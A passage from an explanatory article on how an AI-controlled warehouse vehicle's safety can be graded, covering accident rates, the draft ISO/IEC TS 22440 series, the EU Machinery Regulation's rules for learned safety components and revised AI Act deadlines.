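The accident rate is the best single number, because it combines the headings according to their effect on people. With two scanners and the original policy, it would be 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. But that figure is correct only for one policy version, one operating profile and dry floors, and an engineer can't tell from it what to fix. A maker could publish it with those conditions, have it expire at the next retraining, and include the five headings to explain it. Calling the vehicle "SIL 3" because its scanners qualify for that level would be misleading.

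### The rules in late 2026

No published standard grades a whole arrangement like this one. The nearest work is the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which builds on TR 5469. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, including conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, so the guidance should apply directly to the warehouse vehicle.

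Part 3 will contain examples of application. The Serbian standards institute's project page shows that voting and comments on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. The draft can still change considerably, and the result will be a technical specification, which carries less weight than a full international standard. For now, the vehicle's builder has to combine the existing machinery standards with its own safety argument.

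The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive, will add requirements from 20 January 2027. It explicitly counts software that performs a safety function as a safety component. It also requires an independent body to take part in assessing machine-learning components with "self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions.

The regulation thus distinguishes parts by whether they perform a safety function, much as IEC 61508-1 does. The warehouse policy would stay outside this part of the list as long as the scanner, fallback and interlock perform all the safety functions. If the builder replaced the scanner's program with a neural network, or relied on the policy to avoid overhanging loads, the learned part could need independent assessment. How far "self-evolving" applies to a network that stops learning before delivery is open to interpretation, and the builder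 would be wise to settle this with an assessor early.

An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation applies from an earlier date, so a builder planning to sell the vehicle in early 2027 can't wait for TS 22440 or the AI Act to settle how much credit a learned layer should get.
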